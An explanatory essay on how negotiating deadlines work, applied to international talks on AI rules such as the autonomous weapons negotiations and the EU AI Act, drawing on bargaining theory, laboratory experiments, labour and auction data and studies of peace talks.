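# Deadlines in Negotiating Rules for AI

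## What deadlines are and what they are meant to do

A negotiating deadline is a date by which the parties are supposed to reach agreement. Mediators use deadlines in peace talks, unions and employers use them in wage talks, and governments use them for laws and treaties, mainly because talks without a deadline can go on for years without agreement.

Drift does more harm when the subject of the talks keeps changing, and AI changes within months. Governments are in their fourteenth year of discussing autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force without human intervention. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. In the same week, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,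 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the testing group METR, reported that the AI abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A description of the technology that is accurate when negotiations begin may therefore be outdated by the time they end.

### Five kinds of date

People tend to use "deadline" for several kinds of date that come with rules for AI. It helps to distinguish them, because missing a date may be an embarrassment or a breach of law, depending on which kind it is.

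- A deadline is the date by which negotiators are supposed to reach agreement. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed 2026 for a treaty on autonomous weapons in July 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). He repeated the date in his *Secretary-General's video message to the informal consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).
- An application date is the date from which people must obey a rule that lawmakers have already adopted. The EU's AI Act has several. Its rules for one group of "high-risk" systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026).
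- An expiry date, or sunset, is the date on which a rule or promise ends unless someone renews it. A parliament that was unsure about AI tutors in schools, for instance, could ban them for three years and leave its successor to renew the ban or let it lapse.
- A review date is the date on which the parties must re-examine a rule, which stays in force in the meantime. The autonomous weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the November 2026 meeting was that treaty's seventh review conference. The convention went on binding its members whatever the meeting decided.
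- A capability trigger has no place on the calendar. It is a measured level of AI ability or computing power that sets off a duty or a review. The AI developer Anthropic has a threshold of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, Anthropic will have met it when AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause.

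People can disagree about whether a trigger has been met, which isn't a problem with a fixed date such as 2 December 2027. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, while Cotra interpreted the evidence as showing that the company had already crossed it.

The dates also differ in legal force. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith (2015, *International Law as Behavior Symposium*) points out that many negotiating deadlines are purely political, whereas missing a date written into a treaty can violate the treaty. Her example is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiators used deadlines while they drafted it, and no state would have broken the law by missing one. The finished treaty gave its members ten years from its entry into force to destroy their chemical weapons, with a possible extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia missed that deadline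 and so violated the treaty. Guterres's 2026 deadline was political, so no government broke the law when the Geneva conference ended without a treaty.

### Natural and artificial deadlines

Some deadlines come from outside the talks, such as the date of an election, or the day a negotiator's mandate lapses or a ceasefire runs out. These are natural deadlines (much of the literature calls them "practical"), and the parties cannot control them. An artificial deadline is one that a party, a mediator or a chair picks as a move in the negotiation. Everyone in the talks knows that whoever picked it can usually pick another.

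Geoffrey Berridge, who wrote a well-known textbook on diplomacy, holds that artificial deadlines "are not deadlines at all" unless someone ties them to a date that has meaning independent of the negotiators. In *Time to Agree*, a doctoral thesis on peace negotiations, Pinfari (2010) thinks this draws the line too sharply. A date puts pressure on negotiators only if they believe in it, and a mediator who has credibly committed to walking out can create that belief as well as a fixed date can. Some dates that seem fixed can also be changed, as when a delegate rebooks a flight home. Berridge counts the end of a summit as a practical deadline, but Pinfari counts it as artificial because the hosts can add a few days if a deal looks close.

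Pinfari seems right about the psychology, but the distinction is still worth keeping because a natural deadline is already credible, while a chair has to make a chosen one credible. Guterres's deadline of 2026 shows the difficulty. His term ends at the close of that year, which limited what he could achieve in office, but nothing in particular happens on 1 January 2027 for the governments he was addressing.

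Hard deadlines are at the opposite extreme from such target dates. The parties cannot move them and stand to lose a lot by missing them. Britain's departure from the EU had a nearly hard deadline. Once the UK gave formal notice under Article 50 of the EU treaty, it had two years to agree on terms, and it could extend that period only with the consent of the other member states. The EU refused to negotiate until the UK had given notice. *Tik tok tactics*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, says this refusal immediately shifted the balance of power to the EU.

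### What the parties are left with

The deadline had that effect only because of the disagreement outcome, which is what each party is left with if they reach no agreement. For the UK this was an exit with no deal, which Esade calls potentially catastrophic. The EU could face that outcome more calmly.

Suppose two governments are bargaining over gains worth 10 in total, and that without a deal the first keeps 4 and the second keeps 1. The first will refuse any share below 4, and the second will accept any share above 1, so every possible deal gives the first between 4 and 9. Setting a deadline doesn't change these numbers. A hard deadline makes the outcome without a deal arrive on a known day, so both governments have to compare the current offer with it.

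A soft deadline often fails to make negotiators face the disagreement outcome, because if they miss the date they can schedule another meeting. Even if the talks ended, the lack of a treaty would be no hardship for a government that is developing AI weapons and wants no limits on them.

Such a government has most power under a consensus rule, which lets any one party block a decision. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries, works this way. Under majority voting, the states that want a treaty could outvote a reluctant one. Under consensus, they have to offer every member something at least as good as what it would have without an agreement, so the member most comfortable without one sets the limit on what the text can contain. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account published by a group that campaigns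 for a treaty, reports that a clear majority in Geneva had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The final text kept the 2028 date but weakened the task to one in which states "elaborate" an instrument.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition led by Niki Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a short list of things that AI must never do or be used for. Its organisers argue that such a minimal agreement is feasible because even rival states want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders.

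### What would count as a better agreement

Whether deadlines work depends on what one wants from them. Pinfari complains that manuals for diplomats mostly cover whether a deadline will get the parties to sign something, and say little about how good the agreement is or how long it will last. A more useful assessment of any negotiation covers whether the parties reach agreement, what the agreement contains, who gains from it, and whether it lasts.

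The first is the easiest to observe. A negotiation that ends without agreement is an impasse, and one can count impasses.

Assessing an agreement's content takes more judgement. Pinfari scores peace agreements by breadth, meaning how much of the underlying dispute they settle, so a bare ceasefire ranks low and a settlement of the whole conflict ranks high. The comparable questions for AI rules are which systems a text covers, how demanding its duties are, and whether it binds anyone.

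Even a broad and binding agreement can give most of the benefit to whichever side had less to lose by waiting.

Durability is how long an agreement holds and its parties keep carrying it out. Pinfari's measure gives an agreement the full score if it ended the conflict at once and nobody abandoned it within five years, and zero if it failed within one year. Battle deaths can't be used to judge an AI agreement, but researchers could look at whether states ratify it, obey it and stay in it.

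An agreement can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, people usually worry that deadlines get agreements signed by weakening their content.

Speed, meaning how early an agreement arrives, is separate from all four, and an early agreement can be as bad as a late one. But when the technology is changing, reaching an agreement early can be valuable in itself. Many of the groups pressing for rules on AI weapons want them before the weapons become common, because it is easier to stop armies from buying a weapon than to take it away from them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* makes a similar argument about AI in general, urging governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes".

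Early negotiators know less, though. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots. According to the European Parliament, the Parliament and the Council of member governments added that chapter before the final version came out in 2024. If the EU had rushed the original text into law, it would have had rules sooner, but none written for the systems that most people now think of as AI.

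### The case for deadlines and the case against

Supporters of deadlines argue that without one, each side loses little by holding out for better terms, and the senior politicians who could make concessions turn their attention elsewhere. Dennis Ross, who mediated between Israelis and Palestinians for the Clinton administration, thought deadlines critical to making a negotiation work. Carl Stevens, who studied labour bargaining in the 1960s, argued that an approaching deadline reduces bluffing and also changes the worst terms each side will accept. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled earlier studies and found that high time pressure made both concessions and agreements more likely. Even a date of little practical importance can help. When the US Senate was considering the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the Clinton administration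 warned that the country would lose influence over the treaty's new organisation unless it ratified by the end of April, when the treaty entered into force. Galbraith doubts that the exact day mattered much, but thinks the deadline helped to get the treaty through a Republican-controlled Senate. For AI, supporters can add that delay prolongs the period without rules.

Critics doubt that deadlines speed up negotiations much, and think that they make the agreements worse. Farber's *Racing the clock* (2017) surveys lawmaking from US agency rules to international negotiations and finds that deadlines often bring only modest gains in speed, perhaps sometimes none. They can also lower the quality of decisions and encourage brinkmanship, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give way at the last minute. Psychologists whose work Pinfari reviews found that people short of time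 take in less information, stick to one strategy and find fewer alternatives. They found that the damage is worst when the issues are complex or the information ambiguous, and both are true of AI. Pinfari then compared 68 rounds of talks in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. High time pressure was associated with broad agreements in some cases and limited ones in others, but the more durable agreements were consistently associated with low time pressure or none. This correlation may somewhat overstate the benefit of low time pressure, because mediators are more likely to set a deadline when the parties are intransigent, and agreements between such parties might have broken down anyway.

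## Why bargainers wait until the last moment

Agreements tend to bunch just before deadlines. Unions and employers often settle as the old contract runs out, and many litigants settle days before a trial. Economists call this the deadline effect. Some of it is surely procrastination, but bargainers can also have good reasons to hold back a concession until the end. These reasons matter to anyone setting a deadline, because a date that a chair picks to speed up the talks can also give everyone a reason to delay concessions until then.

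### The power of the last offer

The two governments from the earlier example, A and B, are bargaining over gains worth 10. Without a deal, A keeps 4 and B keeps 1. Suppose the talks end at midnight, there is time for only one more offer, and each government will accept any offer that leaves it no worse off than no deal.

A final offer that the other side has no time to counter is an ultimatum. If A makes the final offer, it can propose 9 for itself and 1 for B. B may resent this, but refusing would also leave it with 1. If B makes the final offer instead, it can propose 4 for A and keep 6. In this example, the right to make the final offer is worth 5 to either government.

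If both governments know a day ahead that A will make the last offer, A will turn down anything below 9 that day because it can get 9 by waiting. The best B can do is therefore to offer 9, and the same is true of every earlier day, back to the opening session. Game theorists call this backward induction because they work out the last step of a game and then reason towards the beginning.

Backward induction explains who gains but not why the governments wait. If both can see that the talks will end with 9 for A and 1 for B, they could sign on the first day and save the expense of more talks. This is true even if they don't know who will go last. If a coin toss at midnight decides who makes the last offer, A can expect 6.5 on average and B 3.5, so they could agree on that split now. A theory of delay also needs a reason why an early offer would leave whoever makes it worse off.

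### Why an early concession is costly

The most familiar reason to delay a concession is that it gives away information. B would accept 1, but A may suspect that B needs 3. If B asks for only 2 in the first week, A learns that B doesn't need 3 and can press for less. B therefore does better to act as if it needs 3 for as long as possible.

Private deadlines create the same problem. If B has to finish by June for domestic reasons and A can continue until December, a generous early offer from B hints at the June deadline, and A gains by waiting until then. Even if A accepts B's first offer at once, B has probably offered more than it needed to.

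*Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (2013), by William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz, models a seller who makes a series of offers to a buyer. Only the buyer knows how much the good is worth to them. Buyers who value it highly accept early, at high prices, and the seller gradually lowers the price for the rest. A burst of sales then happens at the deadline, when the buyer can no longer hope for a better offer. In this model, making the outcome of not agreeing worse leads to more agreements, and a larger share of them happen at the deadline. A plausible reason is that when both sides dread ending up without a deal, the final offer will probably be one they can both accept, which gives the buyer more reason to wait for it.

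Delay can also arise when neither side has private information. In a 1993 model by Chaim Fershtman and Daniel Seidmann, a player who rejects an offer can never later accept a worse one. Real negotiators may be in a similar position after publicly refusing an offer, because signing for less would be humiliating.

The coin toss example shows why this matters. If A offers B 3.5 today, exactly what B could expect from waiting, B would ordinarily have no reason to refuse. Under Fershtman and Seidmann's rule, though, B can refuse and treat 3.5 as a floor. If A wins the toss, it will have to give B at least 3.5, and if B wins, it will take 6. B therefore refuses, because refusing is worth 4.75 on average. B would refuse any offer below 6 for the same reason, and 6 is the most it could get. A would rather wait, and expect 6.5, than give B 6 now and keep 4. B faces the same problem in making an offer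 to A, so neither government has any reason to make a serious offer before the last day.

In Ching-to Albert Ma and Michael Manove's 1993 model, bargainers choose when to make their offers. The players take turns, but each can delay an offer as long as they like, and an offer takes an unpredictable amount of time to reach the other side. Each player wants to deliver an offer too late for the other to make a counteroffer, but an offer sent too late may miss the deadline. The players therefore stall at first, then make and reject offers, and agree late if they agree at all. Sometimes they miss the deadline even though a deal would have benefited both and neither made a mistake, so the collapse of real talks at a deadline doesn't necessarily mean that somebody miscalculated.

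However, *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) shows that delay can improve the parties' decision, because the harm it does them can make them more forthcoming about what they know. A deadline can interfere with this. It may cause stalling, in which the parties stop conceding at some point and resume only at the end, or deadlock, in which they stop for good. Extending the deadline hurts parties who are stalling but helps those who are deadlocked. When the initial conflict is moderate, the best policy is to have a deadline and set it some way off. This advice would be hard to apply, because a chair facing delegates who refuse to concede can't easily tell until the last day whether they are stalling or deadlocked.

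### Late agreement in the laboratory

The best-known demonstration of the deadline effect is *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker. Pairs of players bargained by computer over how to divide a set of lottery tickets, and could make any offers they liked until a fixed deadline. Many of the agreements came in the final seconds. When the experimenters changed the bargaining conditions, this bunching varied far less than other features of the results.

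Free-form bargaining of this kind shows that people settle late, but not whether they waited on purpose or just needed the time. The game in *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) helps to separate the two. A proposer and a responder divide 25 tokens worth five cents each. The proposer makes an offer in whole tokens. If the responder rejects it, the proposer must either make a higher offer or end the game, in which case both get nothing. The responder can also leave an offer unanswered and wait for a better one. The 96 participants, mostly Boston-area students, kept the same role for 25 games, with a randomly chosen partner each time. Some groups had no deadline, while others had three minutes or one minute. Pairs who ran out of time got nothing.

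For players who care only about money, the deadline should reverse the result. Without one, every rejection leaves the proposer to choose between nothing and a slightly smaller share, so the responder can keep rejecting until the offer reaches 24 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer one token.

The actual results were much less extreme. The earnings in the table are averages over all games, and failed games count as zero.

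| Deadline | Games that ended in agreement | Average accepted offer to the responder | Proposer's earnings per game | Responder's earnings per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 262 of 300 (87%) | 13.34 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| Three minutes | 359 of 450 (80%) | 11.48 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| One minute | 351 of 450 (78%) | 10.52 | 11.3 | 8.2 |

Deadlines shifted the split towards the proposers, as the theory predicts, but responders still got far more than one token. That fits many bargaining experiments in which people turn down offers they find unfair. Proposers could also be stubborn. Without a deadline, all 38 failures happened because a proposer gave up, and 25 of them came after the responder had rejected an offer of 13 tokens, slightly more than half.

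The last two columns matter more for anyone thinking of imposing a deadline. With the one-minute limit, responders earned about 3.4 fewer tokens per game than with no deadline, while proposers earned only about 1.1 more. The difference was lost because more games failed. Some of the failures in the one-minute games may have been accidental, since a player could run out of time by responding slowly.

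Three minutes, by contrast, was plenty of time to reach an agreement. Without a deadline, 42% of the agreements came within the first 40 seconds. With a three-minute deadline, only 15% came that early, and 76% came in the last 20 seconds. Responders usually accepted within a few seconds of the final offer, so the proposers caused the delay. On average, they made their last offer about a minute later than proposers with no deadline.

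In this game, a deadline slowed agreement down. That doesn't show that deadlines slow down diplomacy, because students in a laboratory can't let talks drift for fourteen years, as diplomats can. But bargainers with more time than they need may well use all of it, so a generous deadline can delay a deal that was available much earlier.

Gneezy and colleagues also ran a version in which the proposer could break off with one responder and turn to another. Accepted offers fell to 10.60 tokens without a deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute one. By the last five games with a deadline, they had fallen to 7.07 as proposers learned to wait longer. Yet 224 of the 225 games with the deadline ended in a deal. The higher failure rate in the two-player game therefore depended on the responder's veto as well as the deadline. The responder lost that veto once the proposer had someone else to deal with.

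### Wages, lawsuits and auctions

People also bargain late outside the laboratory, when they have much more at stake than $1.25. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, examined 5,002 labour contract negotiations in the United States between 1970 and 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. The deadline for agreeing on a new contract is the date the old one expires. Excluding contracts that the parties renegotiated and put into effect early, only 12% of the negotiations ended before that date, and about 31% ended on it or the day after. Of the negotiations still open each day, 15% settled on the expiry date and 24% the next day. The daily rate then fell to about 4% and later to 2%.

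That is a clear deadline effect, but the remaining 57% of the negotiations ran past the date. Under US labour law, employees can generally keep working on the terms of the expired contract while talks continue, which Cramton and Tracy call a holdout. In 47% of negotiations the dispute took the form of a holdout alone, while 10% involved a strike. Half of the disputes still unsettled more than a day after expiry lasted more than 37 days. A contract's expiry therefore puts limited pressure on parties who can carry on much as before.

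Cramton and Tracy's model suggests that some of the delay conveys useful information. A union usually doesn't know how much a firm can afford to pay, and every firm has an incentive to understate it. A firm that makes a lot of money from its workers loses a lot during a strike, so it prefers to settle quickly at a high wage. A firm that makes little from them loses less, so it can more easily wait. Enduring a strike is therefore more credible evidence of a tight budget than anything the firm's managers could write.

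Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. In a sample of civil cases from a 1983 study by Williams, which Gneezy and colleagues cite, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% settled on the day of the trial. Lawyers are still collecting evidence in the months before a trial, so the two sides may settle late because that is when they finally know how strong their cases are. This possibility makes the figures weaker evidence of strategic waiting.

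Online auctions provide a better test, because eBay and Amazon once ran similar auctions with different endings. An eBay auction closed at a fixed time, while on Amazon any bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid. On both sites, buyers could enter the highest price they would pay, and the site would bid for them, going only as high as needed to beat the next bidder. In principle, a buyer could do this on the first day and never bid again.

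In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 eBay auctions with 240 Amazon auctions from late 1999 and early 2000. On eBay, 89 auctions received a bid in the last minute, and 29 in the last ten seconds. On Amazon, one auction received a bid in the last minute before it was due to close, and none did in the last ten seconds. If procrastination were the main cause, late bids should have been about equally common on both sites.

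Bidders with longer records bid later on eBay and, less clearly, earlier on Amazon, which suggests that they had learned from experience when to bid under each site's closing rule. Late bidding on eBay was most common for antiques, where other bidders can infer from an expert's bid that an item is valuable. Experts who wait avoid giving away that information. Negotiators similarly worry that an early offer will reveal what they know.

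Late bidders knew their bids might not arrive in time. Roth and Ockenfels sent questionnaires to 368 people who had bid in the last minute on eBay. About a fifth replied, so the answers may not be typical. Of those who replied, 91% said they usually planned to bid late, and 86% had at least once started a bid that failed to arrive before the close. Ma and Manove's bargainers run the same risk when they hold back an offer.

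People chose which site to use, so eBay might have attracted more of the bidders who like to wait. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, ruled this out by assigning participants to closing rules at random. About 40% of bidders bid late in the first auction, whatever the rule. By the eighteenth, the share had fallen to about 10% where a late bid extended the auction. It had risen to about 50% under a fixed close where one late bid in five was lost, and to about 80% under a fixed close where every late bid got through. The closing rule alone was enough to produce the difference, and bidders waited more when late bids were sure to get through.

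Making the deadline unpredictable is another way to make waiting riskier. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2025), in *Bargaining and Deadlines*, registered an experiment in which a buyer and a seller have either exactly 90 seconds or a period that ends at a random moment up to 16 seconds later. The uncertainty might lead people to agree earlier, or it might leave more of them without a deal. The second possibility is serious because failure is common in this kind of task. In a closely related earlier experiment in the same laboratory, about a quarter of the pairs who could have gained from a deal failed to reach one.

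### From two bargainers to many governments

A treaty conference differs from all of these settings, but several of the reasons for waiting apply to it at least as strongly. Delegates arrive with confidential instructions about what they can accept, and each early concession helps the others guess those instructions. Under a consensus rule, no government wants to agree first, because it would then have nothing left to trade, while the last few holdouts can demand concessions in return for their agreement.

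In the version of the 25-token game with two responders, a proposer who could turn to someone else nearly always got a deal and conceded little. States drafting a treaty under majority voting are in a somewhat similar position, because they can drop a demanding government and look for another vote. Under consensus they need every member's agreement, just as the proposer needed the only responder's agreement in the two-player game, where a deadline came with more failures. The analogy is limited, because a government that loses a vote can usually refuse to join the treaty, while the abandoned responder got nothing.

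The disagreement outcome probably matters even more than the voting rule. Fuchs and Skrzypacz's model implies that a deadline will produce few last-minute agreements when the parties are comfortable without an agreement. The labour data fit this, since most negotiations ran past the expiry date when people could keep working on the old terms. Governments in the autonomous weapons talks are even more comfortable because they can simply schedule another meeting, so an approaching target date was unlikely to be enough to make the most reluctant of them concede.

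Other parts of the theory apply poorly to treaty negotiations. In most of the models and experiments, the players divide a fixed sum, so a deal in the last second is worth as much in total as a deal in the first minute. Treaty negotiators also have to discover what deals are possible. One government may care mainly about inspections and another about export rules, and they need time to find out that they can trade one for the other. If they conceal what they want until the last week, the text they write then may be worse for all of them. Waiting is therefore probably more harmful in treaty negotiations than in the experiments.

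It is also unclear who makes the last offer at a conference. Often it is the chair, who circulates a compromise text near the end and asks whether anyone objects. That gives the chair some of the proposer's power, although a chair is supposed to use it to find a text everyone can accept, not to claim a larger share. An offer made in the last minute is of little use if delegates need to send it home for approval, so the period in which an ultimatum works is probably the last few days of a conference, or the last night if ministers are in the room.

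Governments also have to negotiate with each other again. The laboratory players were anonymous and changed partners every game, so making a surprise demand at the last moment could not hurt them later. A delegation that does this on the final evening may get what it wants but find that nobody trusts it at the next meeting. Hosts can also let the talks run past the deadline, as sometimes happens in diplomacy, which weakens any plan that relies on the other side having no time to reply.

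A conference could adopt Amazon's rule, so that any new proposal on the last day automatically gave everyone another day to respond. That would remove much of the advantage of surprise. But an auction with this rule ends because each bid must be higher than the last, and eventually nobody wants to pay more. Treaty amendments have no such limit, so a government that preferred no treaty could keep the conference open indefinitely by proposing a new amendment every day.

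## Whether time pressure makes agreements rarer or worse

A tight deadline gives bargainers less time to waste, but it may not leave them enough time to agree. Experimenters can measure this effect by giving similar pairs different time limits and counting how many fail to agree.

### Ninety seconds instead of ten minutes

In an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students worked in pairs, playing department heads who had to divide a salary budget. Each student first took a general knowledge quiz and learned which of the two had scored higher. They read that management used to divide 21,000 points two to one in favour of the better performer. A die roll then changed the budget to either 15,000 or 27,000 points, and the pair had to agree on a new division by exchanging offers and messages on screen. If they failed, both got nothing.

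This meant the higher-scoring student could appeal to the old two-to-one division, and the lower-scoring student could answer that an equal split was fairer. Their first offers reflected these arguments. Higher scorers asked for 69% of the budget on average, while lower scorers offered them 50%.

Each pair bargained once, with a limit of ten minutes, 90 seconds or 45 seconds. With ten minutes, 4 of 89 pairs (4.5%) failed to reach an agreement. With 90 seconds, 22 of 70 pairs (31.4%) failed, and with 45 seconds, 38.1% did.

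Slow typing doesn't explain this, since pairs with 90 seconds still exchanged 5.2 offers on average, compared with 11.5 for pairs with ten minutes. The first offers were about equally far apart in both groups, and the pairs that agreed conceded about as much. A pair that starts far apart can probably close the gap in ten minutes of argument but not in 90 seconds. The data give this explanation some support, since time pressure seemed to do more harm when the first offers were further apart, but they aren't conclusive.

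The agreements changed little under time pressure. Higher scorers received 59% of the budget on average with ten minutes and 60% with 90 seconds. Equal splits became less likely, but two-to-one splits didn't become reliably more common. People in a hurry may rely more on precedent. In a treaty negotiation, that would help any government that likes the wording of an earlier agreement.

Pairs given ten minutes took 395 seconds on average to agree, and only about 13% of their agreements came in the first two minutes. Yet more than two-thirds of the pairs given 90 seconds reached a deal. Cutting the limit from ten minutes to 90 seconds brought agreements forward by about five minutes and reduced their number by more than a quarter. Whether the time saved is worth the lost agreements depends on how harmful delay is, and in this experiment delay did no harm.

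Time pressure might do less harm among experienced negotiators. In a 2003 experiment, Sutter, Kocher and Strauss found that responders under time pressure rejected about 60% of ultimatum offers, compared with 20% when they had more time. The difference disappeared when people played the game repeatedly.

### People who answer to someone else

Many other experiments had the opposite result, so the 1998 meta-analysis, *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, came out in favour of time pressure overall. But time pressure affected bargaining strategy less in complex negotiations and against inflexible opponents who bargained hard. Talks on AI weapons are complex, and some of the governments in them are very inflexible, so the average probably overstates how much a deadline would soften positions there. The effect was also stronger when the deadline was near, so a deadline two years away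 may do little until the second year is almost over.

Whom the negotiators were bargaining for may explain part of the conflict between these results. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) used a game with the payoffs of "chicken", in which each side does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but both do very badly if neither gives way. Time pressure made participants who negotiated only for themselves less competitive and more likely to agree, but it made those who had to answer to constituents more competitive and more likely to end in impasse.

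A fairly natural explanation is that a representative has to defend the deal afterwards and may find it easier to explain a failure than a hasty concession, while someone bargaining for themselves can quickly decide that a poor deal is better than none. With more time, the representative could prepare their constituents for a compromise.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the Bilkent students kept their own earnings and time pressure still hurt them. But they had competing ideas of what was fair, and the higher scorers could feel they had earned the larger share. Giving up something one feels entitled to may be about as hard as giving up something one has promised to others.

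Diplomats represent their governments, and many also believe that their government's position is the fair one. Experiments in which people bargained for themselves over a simple sum are therefore a poor guide to how diplomats will react to a deadline. Mosterd and Rutte's second group, students who answered to constituents for an hour, is a closer match, but they had much less at stake than a minister facing a parliament.

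### Gains that take time to find

Negotiators in a hurry may fail to reach an agreement, or they may sign one that is worse for both sides than another they could have reached.

Suppose two governments, A and B, are negotiating over inspections and export rules. Winning on inspections is worth 8 points to A and 2 to B, while winning on export rules is worth 2 to A and 8 to B. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5. If A gets its way on inspections and B on export rules, each gets 8. Researchers call the second kind of deal integrative. The governments can meet halfway without knowing each other's priorities, but they have to learn them to find the better deal.

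In *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations*, Carnevale and Lawler (1986) tested whether time pressure stops people from finding deals that serve both sides' interests. The participants were 96 students at the University of Iowa. Under high time pressure, they had five minutes to agree, and a tape recorder announced the time left every minute. This led to impasses and poor deals among negotiators who were looking out for themselves, but not among pairs with a more cooperative attitude.

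Governments usually pursue their own interests, so the less encouraging half of this result seems more relevant to them. The result also suggests that a chair could reduce the harm from a tight deadline by getting governments to disclose their priorities early, but under the theory of the deadline effect, they have good reasons not to.

Giving negotiators more chances to agree can also make agreement less likely. In *Concession Bargaining*, Alberti and colleagues had 288 participants divide 650 points in pairs. If a pair made no deal, one player got 175 points and the other got 25. Both players stated their demands at the same time. If the demands added up to 650 or less, each player got what they had demanded. If not, they went to another round, where they could lower their demands but not raise them. About 91% of pairs agreed when they had up to three rounds, compared with about 81% when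 they had up to five, because players with more rounds conceded less.

This probably happened in part because bargaining also ended if neither player lowered their demand from one round to the next. A player with four chances to concede may feel safe not conceding in the second round, and if the other player does the same, the negotiation is over. Diplomats, by contrast, can usually resume talks after a week without progress.

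The experiment also limited the number of offers, whereas the Bilkent experiment limited time, so the two results are compatible. People can fail to agree because they have too little time to work out a deal, or because they expect to have more chances than they need.

### When delay improves the decision

Delay can help when negotiators disagree about which policy would work, because each may know something that would change the other's mind. Damiano and colleagues designed their model of the optimal deadline for such cases.

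Suppose two governments have each drafted a scheme for inspecting AI developers and must choose one of the two. A good scheme is worth 10 to each government and a poor one is worth 4. Each government gains another 3 if its own scheme is chosen, perhaps because its companies already comply with it. At most one of the schemes is good, and each government knows only the quality of its own. Neither can pay the other to give way. Both lose something with every week of talks, and if they haven't agreed by the deadline, a coin toss decides.

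If one scheme is good, both governments should want it. Even the government that drafted the poor one would get 10 from the good scheme and only 7 from its own. But it doesn't know whether the other scheme is good. If *p* is the probability that the other scheme is poor as well, accepting it is worth

10(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 10 − 6*p*

on average. That is less than 7 whenever *p* is above 0.5, so a government that thinks the other scheme is probably poor will stick to its own. The other government can insist that its scheme is good, but it would insist on that anyway.

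Holding out is more convincing because a government loses something by doing it. A government with a good scheme loses 9 if the other scheme wins (4 instead of 13), so it never gives way. A government with a poor scheme loses only 3 by giving way if the other scheme is also poor, and gains if the other is good. It therefore gives way some of the time, so the longer a government holds out, the more likely it is that its scheme is good.

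Suppose *p* starts at 0.6. Out of 100 cases, the other scheme is poor in 60 and good in 40. Once a third of the governments with poor schemes have given way, 40 governments with poor schemes and 40 with good ones are still holding out, so the chance that a government still holding out has a poor scheme has fallen to 0.5. If it falls any further, a government with a poor scheme would rather accept the other one than leave the choice to the coin.

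The best deadline is the shortest that gives this process time to work. If the deadline is very short, governments with poor schemes wait for the coin toss, so everyone suffers the delay and learns nothing, and tossing the coin on the first day would have been better. If the deadline is too long, the governments keep talking after they have learned enough to choose well, and the extra delay harms them.

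The best deadline also depends on how suspicious the governments are at the start. If *p* begins below 0.5, they need no time, because a government with a poor scheme will accept the other one immediately. As *p* rises above 0.5, the best deadline gets later, since it takes longer to overcome the suspicion. If *p* is very high, both schemes are probably poor and there is little to learn, so the best deadline is again immediate.

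In the model, negotiators may need time for more than drafting and translation, because they may not believe each other's claims until they see each other accept a loss. The model applies, however, only if each government knows how good its own scheme is. With AI, possibly neither does, in which case holding out shows only how stubborn a government is. Holding out also reveals little about a government that would rather have no treaty, because that government loses so little by it.

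### Agreements that last

Pinfari's study of peace talks can show whether parties kept their agreements, which experiments that end within an hour can't. Each of its 68 episodes begins when someone makes a specific proposal and ends when the parties sign or reject it. Rejected proposals belong in the study because a take-it-or-leave-it deadline can also make a party walk away.

Pinfari analysed the episodes with fuzzy-set comparison, a method for finding patterns in a moderate number of cases. The researcher scores each episode between 0 and 1 on every condition that might matter, such as deadlines, the intensity of the conflict or the number of issues. A score of 0.2 means the condition was largely absent, and 0.8 means it was largely present. The researcher then looks for combinations of conditions that regularly occur with a durable agreement.

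The Burnham Truce of 1997 shows how the scoring works. It was an early step in ending a war over Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea. It scored 0 for practical deadlines and 0.4 for artificial ones, so it scored 1 and 0.6 for their absence. It also scored 0.8 for complex decision-making and 0.8 for cultural differences. An episode's score for a combination is the lowest of its scores for the parts, so Burnham scored 0.6 for all four together. Its durability score was 1. When episodes nearly always score at least as high on durability as on the combination, the combination has high "consistency", and the researcher treats it as one route to a durable agreement. The method doesn't estimate how much longer an agreement would have lasted without a deadline, and many scores depend on judgement.

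Most of the time pressure in these talks came from the mediators and the parties. Pinfari found no practical deadline, such as an election or the end of a ceasefire, in 71% of the episodes. Artificial deadlines scored above the midpoint in 62%, often because a foreign government was hosting a summit. Mediators could therefore have relaxed much of the pressure.

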